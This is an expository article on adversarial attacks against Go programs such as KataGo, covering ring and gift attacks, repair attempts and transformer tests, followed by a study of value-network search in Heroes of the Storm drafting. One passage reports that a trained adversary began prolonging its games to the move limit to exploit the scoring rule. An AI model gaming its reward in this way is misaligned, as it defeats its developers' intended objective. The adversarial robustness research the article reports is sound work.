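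Pelrine analysed a typical game for *Adversarial policies in Go*, with KataGo using 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played badly from the start, and within ten moves KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. On move 20, the adversary began building a small group that was dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. KataGo's surrounding stones linked up into a ring, and from move 74 the adversary built a wall around them. This took more than a hundred moves, and KataGo often played elsewhere instead of responding.

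Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that Pelrine thought even someone who had played for a few months might find. It did not play them, and after the adversary's next move the ring was lost. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover.

In most such games, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more gradually. Whichever side wins, the margin is usually huge. The team's website shows ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won seven of them by more than 100 points and one by 47.5. It lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points, because it gives up most of the board to set up the ring and has little left if the capture fails.

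### Why more search helps so little

The adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests, which Wang and colleagues ran against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games at that setting, the true win rate could be from about 58% to 83%. KataGo also had to run 1,024 search threads to finish in a reasonable time, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on a single thread.

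KataGo's network scores the ring as safe until just before it is captured, so nearly every position in the search tree has the same error. Suppose 1,000 visits pass through a careless move and 10 of them reach the capture. If those 10 return 0.01 and the rest return 0.99, the average is still 0.98, which is too high to make KataGo defend. A reader of *Beyond the Board*, an article about later attacks on KataGo, suggested that the network may also rate the moves leading to the capture so low that the search hardly ever tries them.

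Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to find the right move. Pelrine selected ten positions from games KataGo lost, each at its last chance to save the game. KataGo found a winning move in none of the ten positions with 1,600 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search helped, but these positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits.

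The final adversary, which had trained against far more search, made the danger harder for KataGo to detect. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins at the lower setting. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible sequences. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost despite a very large search of 1 million visits, and reran KataGo on them with 1 billion. It still chose a losing move in all five, though choosing positions from these lost games had selected for difficult cases.

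Some of KataGo's improvement with search also came from mistakes by the adversary, which still predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search. Against KataGo with 1 million visits, the adversary lost 9 of 50 games. In five of those losses, it reached a winning position but then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues had it predict KataGo's moves using a search of 10 to 100,000 visits, depending on the position, it found the winning move in all five. An adversary that accounted for KataGo's search would probably have won more than 82% of its games.

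### Who can use the attack

*Human games*, another page on the team's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the new adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250. The team let the public play the new adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can carry out the attack without a computer. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, gives instructions. The player makes a small group in KataGo's territory, just big enough to live, and lets KataGo surround it. Meanwhile the player loosely surrounds KataGo's stones, then starts to fill their liberties. The player may seem likely to lose this race by a normal count, but KataGo tends to play elsewhere until it is too late. The attack still takes considerable skill, according to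 the post. Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, which the post compares to an international master in chess.

Pelrine learned the method by studying records of the adversary's games, and then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. Pelrine also captured the ring in the remaining game, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each program used 100,000 visits per move.

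The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. In these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves. A member of the team pointed out, though, that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the top 250.

Despite the low rates, the other programs also misjudge rings. Wu entered test positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs that cyclic attacks work against. Separately, Timbers and others at DeepMind trained an opponent that won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% against one with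 800 visits. That copy was probably weaker than the versions of KataGo that Wang and colleagues beat.

### What goes wrong inside the network

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on the forum post. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer updates every point on the board from the points right next to it, so information travels one point per layer. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total in one direction from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties and correcting for any empty point that touches more than one of the group's stones. This gives the right answer for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring the total returns to where it started and goes round again, counting the same liberties again.

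In the diagram above, the ring has 16 stones and one liberty. The star touches two of the stones, but with the correction it adds only one to the count on each lap. A count that travelled 48 steps would go round three times and reach three liberties. This would make the group look safer than it is, so the network would not defend it. To avoid the error, a network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Training does little to teach this because large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare, occurring in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games by Wu's estimate. Wu expects no trouble with very small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

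There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu found that KataGo evaluated a position correctly after he edited it to break the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, changing or moving one or two stones, and compared the numbers inside the network. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board, and a few of these channels changed across the whole board. The same channels differed between this network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. Since the two networks already differed greatly around layer 21, layer 26 may show the effects of an error that arises earlier.

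None of this shows that the network counts liberties twice. The post's author doubted that this fully explained the problem, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo solves those because they contain no large ring. He was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation that the network is convolutional and had too few examples of rings.

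*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) weakens the explanation based on convolution by reporting that cyclic attacks also beat a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It names self-play training as a likely remaining cause. The shortage of examples is still a plausible explanation, since self-play seldom produces large rings with either kind of network.

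*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* provides the closest look inside such a network, but it examines a different problem, how Leela Zero reads ladders, a capturing pattern that runs diagonally across the board. Its authors expected a good Go network to have a concept of liberties that applies to groups of any size and shape. KataGo's errors with rings suggest that its network learned something that matches this concept only in ordinary positions.

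### Whether a frozen opponent is fair

KataGo could not try something else after losing several games in the same way, as a person would. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter compared the attack to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness. The commenter thought it would be borderline whether someone who won with the resulting plan had really beaten Carlsen.

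The comparison is fair for the adversary's win rate. The 97% measures how a fixed program does against an opponent that has prepared for it at length, not how it would do in a match where both sides can learn. But people normally use Go programs in this fixed form, and anyone who downloads one can study it for as long as they like. KataGo had also played 57 million games against itself without learning to defend its ring-shaped groups.

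Pelrine's results are harder to attribute to unfair access, because he did not query any network during the games and JBXKata005 had no connection with the team. The post's author replied to the commenter that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins, because they have to remember the ideas and apply them at the board. He also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness a much weaker player could exploit so simply.

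Training KataGo against the attack makes the attack harder but does not eliminate it. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, but *Beyond the Board* reports that a new adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

### Whether KataGo was ever superhuman

The post makes a bolder claim in its title, that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. Its author argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that a match score doesn't reflect where that knowledge came from. By that standard, Pelrine is better than JBXKata005, having beaten it 14 games to 1.

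However, Pelrine's wins depend on one plan. ELF OpenGo, which is weaker than KataGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Many professionals used KataGo in the years before the attack, but nobody is known to have exploited its weakness in that time. KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin against people who play normally, but not in the sense that no human can beat it.

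A single rating cannot describe both the adversary's wins against KataGo and its losses to novices. By the usual formula, winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 rating points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo would rate about 4,500 at 512 visits, and it is stronger at 4,096. The adversary would then rate above 5,100, while the top human player was rated 3,845. Ratings imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, but this fails when A has learned only how to beat B.

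### Equal in ordinary play, unequal under attack

Two evenly matched programs can also differ greatly in how easily a trained opponent beats them. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found this in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game researchers designed for AI competitions. Players cannot see each other's hands, and the champion program, ByteRL, chooses moves with a neural network and no search.

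Rubin built a search agent that proposes several plans for its whole turn, then guesses the opponent's hidden cards many times. For each guess, it plays out one turn by the opponent and scores the result with a value network. It chooses the plan with the highest average score. The method is theoretically unsound because it treats each guess as if both players could see all the cards, so Rubin expected that the agent might play well and still be easy to exploit.

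In direct play, one version of the search agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were almost evenly matched. Rubin then trained a separate opponent against each program, keeping the program under attack frozen, as in the attack on KataGo. The opponent trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, while the one trained against the search agent won 61.9%. When the search agent used 64 guesses instead of 16, its trained opponent won 69.3%.

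The gap may partly reflect different test conditions. The search agent had a list of the cards in its opponent's deck during the attacks but not in the direct games. When Rubin gave it the list in direct games, its win rate against ByteRL rose to 59.6%, so the attacked version was probably stronger than ByteRL. Rubin also ran only one attack on each program, so chance may explain some of the difference, including the odd result that more guesses made the agent easier to beat. The strongest version, which searches as much as the competition's time limit allows, has not yet played against a trained opponent.

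## Attempts to repair KataGo

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, first released in 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original ring attack, tested three repairs. The repaired programs beat the original adversary almost every time, but newly trained adversaries beat each of them. The attack had looked easy to repair because an amateur who knows about it can almost always stop it, usually by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring itself.

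Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that doesn't lose through mistakes an ordinary player would avoid, and that quickly overcomes any weakness when it gets more search. It should also take a lot of computation to train an adversary that beats it. Repeating a program's whole training would produce an equally strong opponent, which would win half the games between them, so an attack is efficient only if it takes much less computation than that. They measured computation in days on one V100 graphics processor.

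### Training on ring positions

Wu, KataGo's developer, began the first repair in December 2022. He wrote a set of positions with a ring already on the board, and KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from them. These games supplied the large rings that ordinary self-play lacks. As players online found other versions of the attack, Wu added positions for those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

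The original adversary eventually stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits per move. An adversary later won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network, and it still won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training data, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network.

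Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from the adversary of May 2023 and needed 293 more days of computation, less than 1% of the 41,511 days used to train the May 2024 network.

Examples of one kind of ring do little to protect KataGo against other kinds. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu attributed this partly to the variety of rings, which differ in size, in whether they have an eye, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the group inside is alive. Six such features with three variants each would give 729 kinds of ring. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and Wu thinks the network applies too little of what it learns from those fights to rings. An adversary then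 needs only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges.

### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by further training an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to capture rings. After about 1,700 more days, this adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. In total, its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

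In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and brings a dead group back to life. The simplified diagram shows the lower left corner of the board. A is an adversary stone, K is a KataGo stone, and 1 and 2 are empty points:

```
A A K K
A A K K
1 K 2 K
```

The adversary's group continues upwards, where it has one eye, and KataGo's stones surround it. The group needs a second eye to live. KataGo can easily prevent this, because if the adversary plays at 1, KataGo plays at 2 and the corner is no longer an eye.

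Instead, KataGo plays at 1 itself. Its two stones there now have a single liberty, at 2, and the adversary captures both by playing at 2. KataGo cannot take the capturing stone in return by playing on the point between 1 and 2, because that would restore the exact position from before the gift, and the positional superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary fills the middle point, which turns 1 into an eye and makes the adversary's group safe.

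KataGo can get around the ban if it has a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer. Playing the threat and the reply changes the board, so the capture no longer repeats a position. In a typical game on the team's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. The same mistake revived one dead group at move 344 and another at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

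KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves those rules forbid. But the forbidden move is still two moves away when KataGo evaluates the gift. Wu reported in the same discussion that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he switched to another version of the rule. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes it harmless. His best guess was that the network had learned to treat it as always harmless.

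Search finds the gift attack more easily than it finds a threat to a ring because the damage comes only two or three moves later, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. Training on examples also worked well. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against that network, so a variant might still work.

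The gift adversary also nearly learned to exploit the scoring of its own training games. These games stopped after 900 moves, and the position at that point decided the winner. Partway through training, the adversary was prolonging 59% of its games to the limit through repeated captures and recaptures. Tseng and colleagues worried that it might reach the limit in positions that counted as wins but would have been losses if play had continued. They began to score all games that reached the limit as losses, and the share fell to 22%. It fell to zero only after they made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest possible defeat.

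### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu repaired KataGo only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training a defender and an adversary in turn, starting with the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength in ordinary Go.

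After nine rounds, the final defender beat all nine adversaries it had trained against (the original and those from the first eight rounds). Learning to stop known attacks took 282 days of computation over the nine rounds, compared with 5,114 for the nine rounds of attack. The defender lost some of its ordinary strength, about 107 rating points at 4,096 visits, and lost 66% of its games against its original version.

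Three new adversaries then played the final defender. One was the adversary from the ninth round, which the defender had not seen. The team trained the other two separately, without using any of the intermediate defenders:

| Adversary | Computation, as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
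| "Atari" | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stall" | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three win by capturing rings. The atari adversary gets its name from the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It also uses a shape called a bamboo joint, which players normally consider strong:

```
K . K
K . K
```

If an opponent plays on one of a joint's two empty points, KataGo plays on the other and its stones stay connected. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring from several joints, surrounds it, and threatens to cut the joints one after another. KataGo connects each time, but each connecting stone fills one of the ring's liberties. In a game on the page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo connected at moves 218 and 220, made its fatal mistake at move 222, and lost the whole ring one move later. Capturing one of the many loose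 adversary stones would have saved the ring.

The stall adversary passes on its first few moves and then builds a fairly conventional ring. The team could not establish why it passes. A person would see that all these variants call for the same defence, but the defender had to learn to counter each one more or less separately.

The rounds also showed that a failed attack can easily be mistaken for a successful defence. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new adversaries did badly against any defender that used 16 visits or more. But the ninth adversary beat those same defenders even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

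### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its network is convolutional. If so, a vision transformer should not have the weakness. Tseng and colleagues built one that divides the board into patches of two by two points, and each layer can relate any patch directly to any other.

They trained the transformer from random weights by self-play, starting with a network of 4 layers, then moving to 8 and finally 16. This took 563 days of computation in total. The transformer plays worse than KataGo with the same amount of search, but they estimate that at 65,536 visits it is about as strong as the best human players. It beat one professional, Yilun Yang, and won one of two games against another, Ryan Li. Li won his game through a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this opening,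 until Wu added positions from it to the training games by hand.

The original adversary had never played against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After 409 more days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional network trained the same way for comparison, so it was not just exploiting a flaw unique to transformers.

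The board's size does not seem to be the problem either. The team set up a ring on an 11×11 board, in a position Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

These results show that convolutional networks aren't the only ones that misjudge rings. They don't refute Wu's account of how KataGo's network goes wrong, because two kinds of network can make the same mistake for different reasons. A shortage of large rings in self-play would affect both kinds. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn how rings differ from other groups. But every program in the comparison used a neural network and learned by self-play, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

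Another transformer might do better, since this one was trained with about a fortieth of the computation used for the 2022 KataGo network and without hand-made ring positions. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would handle ring positions, though this one's failure on a small board makes that less likely. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as more training of the same kind made the program stronger. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of the two designs that evaluated ring positions more accurately than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but still got some wrong.

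### How much harder the attacks became

A repair that fails to stop every attack may still be worth having if it makes attacks expensive. *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks on the repaired programs took more computation to find than the attack on the original KataGo. For the ring attacks that work at 4,096 visits, Tseng and colleagues give these costs in days:

| Network attacked | Adversary's training in total | Last stage of that training | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
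|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 293 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 7,337 | 1,005 | 59% | 42% |

The total rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3, and the attacks became less reliable. The original adversary won 72% of its games even against KataGo at 10 million visits, while none of the later ones reached that figure against a repaired KataGo at 65,536. The low-compute attacks on the nine-round defender almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help them. The 5% figure for the atari adversary also understates its compute relative to the repair, because the comparison includes all of KataGo's earlier training. The nine rounds added about 6,600 days of training, counting the adversaries the defender trained against, and the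 atari adversary took about a fifth of that.

This is real progress, especially for someone who can run a lot of search, but it is less impressive against an attacker who can start from an existing adversary. The third column shows that such an attacker needed only 293 days to beat the May 2024 network, after a year and a half of repairs. The drop from 1,098 days may be partly luck, since Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary trained against the December network had settled on an unusually narrow form of attack. Still, the column gives no sign that each repair made the next attack harder.

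More search also protects KataGo less than it should. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues played each program against a copy of itself, keeping the copy at a fixed number of visits while giving the program more and more. The program needed more extra search to beat the strongest ring adversaries than to beat its own copy, even though those adversaries are weak at ordinary Go. The win rates of the gift, atari and stall adversaries fell faster as search increased.

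### Whether people can use the new attacks

A person may be able to copy a known attack without a computer's help. Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original ring attack, studied the new adversaries' games and then played unaided. *Vision transformer* describes his win against the transformer at 65,536 visits, using the easiest of the four attacks he copied.

He also beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits by building an extra-large ring, on his third attempt. Copying the adversary that had trained against that network was much harder and took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He succeeded by disguising the last threat. His move threatened to cut off a group of stones at the ring's edge, a sensible move in any game, but it also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up those stones, then played elsewhere instead of saving the ring.

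The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo did not search. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that for the attack to work, KataGo has to search the corner enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows. How much it searches the corner depends on the value of its other moves across the board, and the adversary seems able to balance those values far more precisely than a person can.

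### Proposed remedies and KataGo since 2024

KataGo quickly learns to stop any fixed attack, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. Finding those attacks takes a lot of compute, so they recommend looking for more efficient ways to train varied adversaries. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a population of opponents, or that aim for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Programs have used a method of the second kind to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. KataGo could also keep learning while someone attacks it, so that an attack that worked at first might later fail.

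KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. An October 2025 release, listed in the version history under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), added an experimental memory for blind spots, which is off by default. If someone analysing a game steps forward until the search finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the program is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position. This helps with studying a lost game, but KataGo can't step back during play, and by the time it detects the threat to a ring it is often too late.

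The bigger change is in the networks. The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, and they left out a larger type introduced that month because their attack software did not support it. On July 29, 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version that can run transformers, which they described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models. Four weeks later, KataGo's public training run began switching self-play to transformers.

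The earlier transformer's losses give reason to doubt that the new design alone will fix the weakness. But that transformer was small and had seen no hand-made ring positions, whereas KataGo's training run has included them since 2022. If the new networks learned from those games, they combine two repairs that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. Testing the new networks properly would require training an adversary against them, because the earlier repairs also seemed to work until someone trained a new adversary.

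## Hero drafting: search over a value learned from recorded games

People discovered KataGo's blind spots by training programs to find them. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no attacker, where only the program's own search could find errors in its evaluation. Their program chooses teams for the online game Heroes of the Storm, using a value network that learned from 1.94 million recorded games. They measured how far the search moves away from those games, whether the network is less accurate there, and how much harm its errors do.

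### The draft and the search

In Heroes of the Storm, two teams of five players fight on one of 14 maps, and each player controls a different character, or hero. Before a ranked match, the teams take turns banning six heroes and picking ten from a pool of 90. Some heroes heal, some protect their teammates, and some work much better in combination than others. A draft can end in about 7.2 × 10^14 different match-ups.

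The win-probability network takes as input the heroes on both teams, the map, the players' skill tier and 86 statistics, such as how often certain pairs of heroes have won together. It correctly predicts the winner in 57.5% of games outside its training set. That is high for a prediction made before the match begins, because ranked matches are fairly even.

An earlier program, OpenAI Five, played the similar game Dota 2 and drafted its heroes by applying minimax to a learned win predictor, as *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. It chose from only 17 heroes. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (2020) explains that minimax becomes impractical with about 100 and uses Monte Carlo tree search instead. In *Discriminative neural network for hero selection in professional Heroes of the Storm*, Gourdeau and Archambault (2019) warned that such a search could lead to teams that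 appear in too few recorded games for the win predictor to be reliable. They suggested keeping the search close to what professionals play.

Segan and colleagues also used Monte Carlo tree search, with the same kind of selection formula as KataGo. On the opponent's turns, the search samples moves from a network that imitates human drafters. To score a position, it completes the draft with the imitation network and applies the win-probability network to the two finished teams. The search trains a policy network over 300,000 practice drafts. This policy can draft alone or guide a new search with 200 visits per move. A separate rule prevents teams without a healer, a frontline fighter or a ranged attacker.

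A chess or Go search can reach the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result. A draft ends before the match begins, so a drafting search never reaches a result. It optimizes only the network's score, both in training and in actual drafts.

### How often the search leaves the recorded games

Segan and colleagues counted a team of five as rare if any of its ten trios of heroes appeared in fewer than 25 of the 3.73 million teams in the training games. About 5% of human teams are rare by this definition.

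By this measure, 63% of the policy's teams are rare. Programs without tree search also produce rare teams. Of the teams drafted by a program that looked just one pick ahead, 66% were rare, and the figure was 81% for one that always took the available hero with the highest win rate, so picking strong heroes that people seldom play together is enough to make a team rare.

Most of these teams are close to the limit. In 70% of the policy's rare teams, the rarest trio had appeared between 10 and 24 times, and only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that had never appeared. Ten trios account for 62% of its rare teams, and a single one (Deathwing, Hogger and Samuro) is the rarest trio in 22% of all its teams. The policy's results therefore depend heavily on whether the network scores a handful of trios accurately. The Deathwing trio had appeared only 13 times. A win rate from 13 games has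 a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the network's score for teams with that trio must depend mainly on what it learned about the individual heroes and pairs.

### Whether the network misjudges rare teams more

Segan and colleagues tested the network on 260,539 later games that no program had trained on. They wanted to isolate what it claims about combinations of heroes, so they first fitted a simpler model that only adds up the strengths of individual heroes, with allowances for map and tier. If b is the simpler model's probability of winning and p is the network's, the claimed value of the combination is

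$$I = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

They then found the α and β that best predicted the actual results:

$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \alpha + \beta I\right)$$

The function σ converts the sum back into a probability. A β of 1 means the differences between the network's estimates and the simpler model's are the right size, and a β of 0 means they have no predictive value. For example, if the simpler model gives a team a 50% chance of winning and the network gives it 55%, then with α at 0 and β at 0.87, the team would win about 54.4% of the time.

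If the network were guessing about rare teams, β should be much lower for them. It was not lower in any of four comparisons:

| Games tested | β for rare teams | β for common teams |
|---|---|---|
| Later ranked games | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Same games and others, network trained on data ending four months earlier | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Same, with data ending a year earlier | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Quick Match, a mode without a draft | 0.88 | 0.84 |

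Six other definitions of rarity gave similar results, but β doesn't capture an error that is the same size on every rare team, because α absorbs it. There are some signs of such errors. In Quick Match, rare teams' win rate was about one percentage point lower than the network predicted. In ranked games, results dipped by about 1.8 percentage points for teams whose rarest trio had appeared only one to four times.

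The clearest error in the later ranked games was about the same size for rare and common teams. Among the 10% of teams with the highest predicted combination value, Segan and colleagues found that rare teams fell short of the network's prediction by 1.45 points and common ones by 1.44. This is the winner's curse, and a rule against rare teams would not correct it for the others. The figure for rare teams is much less certain, though, and the data are still consistent with rare teams being overrated by about 2 points more than common ones.

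People chose every team in these tests, and they may have picked rare combinations only when they had reason to expect them to work, as grandmasters did when they moved the queen to the centre. A search that picks the same combinations whenever the score is high could do worse with them than people did, and no amount of data on human teams can rule that out.

### Simulated worlds with known values

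To measure what the errors cost, Segan and colleagues needed to know the true value of teams that nobody had played. They built simulated worlds in which they did:

1. They fitted a second statistical model to the recorded games. It has terms for each hero's strength, for pairs and trios of teammates, and for pairs of opposing heroes.
2. The games leave some uncertainty about every term, so they drew one plausible set of values at random and added small random effects for larger combinations. This set is a world, and it gives every possible team a fixed true strength.
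3. They scored the program's drafts by the true values in each world, using up to 1,000 worlds.
4. In some of the worlds, they ran the search again with the true values in place of the network's scores. The improvement is the cost of the network's errors.

With 200 visits per move, the search gained an average of 1.6 points from the true values, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 3.6 across ten worlds.

Segan and colleagues also generated new results for all the games inside a world, trained a new network on them and searched with it. The search's predictions for the teams it chose were on average 0.6 points below their true values, which is within the margin of error. So the network's errors caused the search to miss better teams, but not to overestimate the ones it chose. This fits the real data, where the predicted combination value is only about 2 points for the policy's teams, compared with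 10 for the human teams that showed the winner's curse.

The worlds match the real data on several measures, including β and the size of the winner's curse, but they are less reliable for the teams that search chooses, which matter most here. When Segan and colleagues generated results from a known world and refitted the model, its 90% intervals contained the true value for 89% to 90% of human teams, but for as few as 63% of the teams that search chose.

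### What it costs to forbid rare teams

The simplest way to keep the search near the data is to forbid any pick that creates a trio with fewer than 25 appearances, unless no other legal pick is left. This reduced the share of rare teams among the policy's drafts from 63% to 0.8%, but it also lowered true strength by 2.6 points. The loss was between 2.2 and 2.7 points in most versions of the simulated worlds. Even a search that used every team's true value lost 3.0 points under the restriction, because many of the forbidden teams were good. Stricter limits led to larger losses, up to 6.0 points when every trio needed 200 appearances.

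The restriction would be worthwhile if rare teams were bad enough. Segan and colleagues lowered the true value of every rare team until the restriction no longer made results worse, which took a reduction of about 4.5 points. The real games are consistent with an extra error of at most about 2 points, and at that level the restriction still made results 1.5 points worse.

Much of the loss arose because the policy had trained without the restriction, so it had learned to build towards teams it could no longer complete and had little practice with the alternatives. Segan and colleagues therefore trained eight policies with the restriction in the search and eight without it. Under the restriction, the first group lost 1.1 points on average and the second lost 2.6, and every policy in the first group lost less than every policy in the second. With a new search at each move, the restricted policies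 were 0.8 points stronger than the ordinary ones without any restriction, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.0, so a small loss is possible. The restricted policies were slightly weaker in worlds built from the same kind of network as the program's own.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records, usually lower the scores of unfamiliar actions instead of forbidding them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. A program that can try an overrated action learns from the result, as NeuroChess did in self-play. A program limited to old records never gets that result, but its training still favours whichever action has the highest score. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the training loss:

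$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

Q(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s. The first average covers the actions the program would currently choose (μ), and the second covers the recorded ones. Suppose the program would choose a hero it scores at 0.58, while people in that situation picked one it scores at 0.52. If α is 2, the penalty is 2 × (0.58 − 0.52) = 0.12. Training can reduce it by lowering the first score or raising the second, which moves the program's choices closer to the recorded ones. Without the second average, the penalty tends to make scores too low, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). On many benchmark tasks, Kumar and colleagues got two to five times the return of earlier methods.

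The drawback is that such a program avoids unfamiliar actions even when they are good, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the program always plays the first machine, even if the second pays more. The paper's own program, which has no such penalty, tries the second machine briefly and keeps whichever is better. Over 33 datasets, it did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

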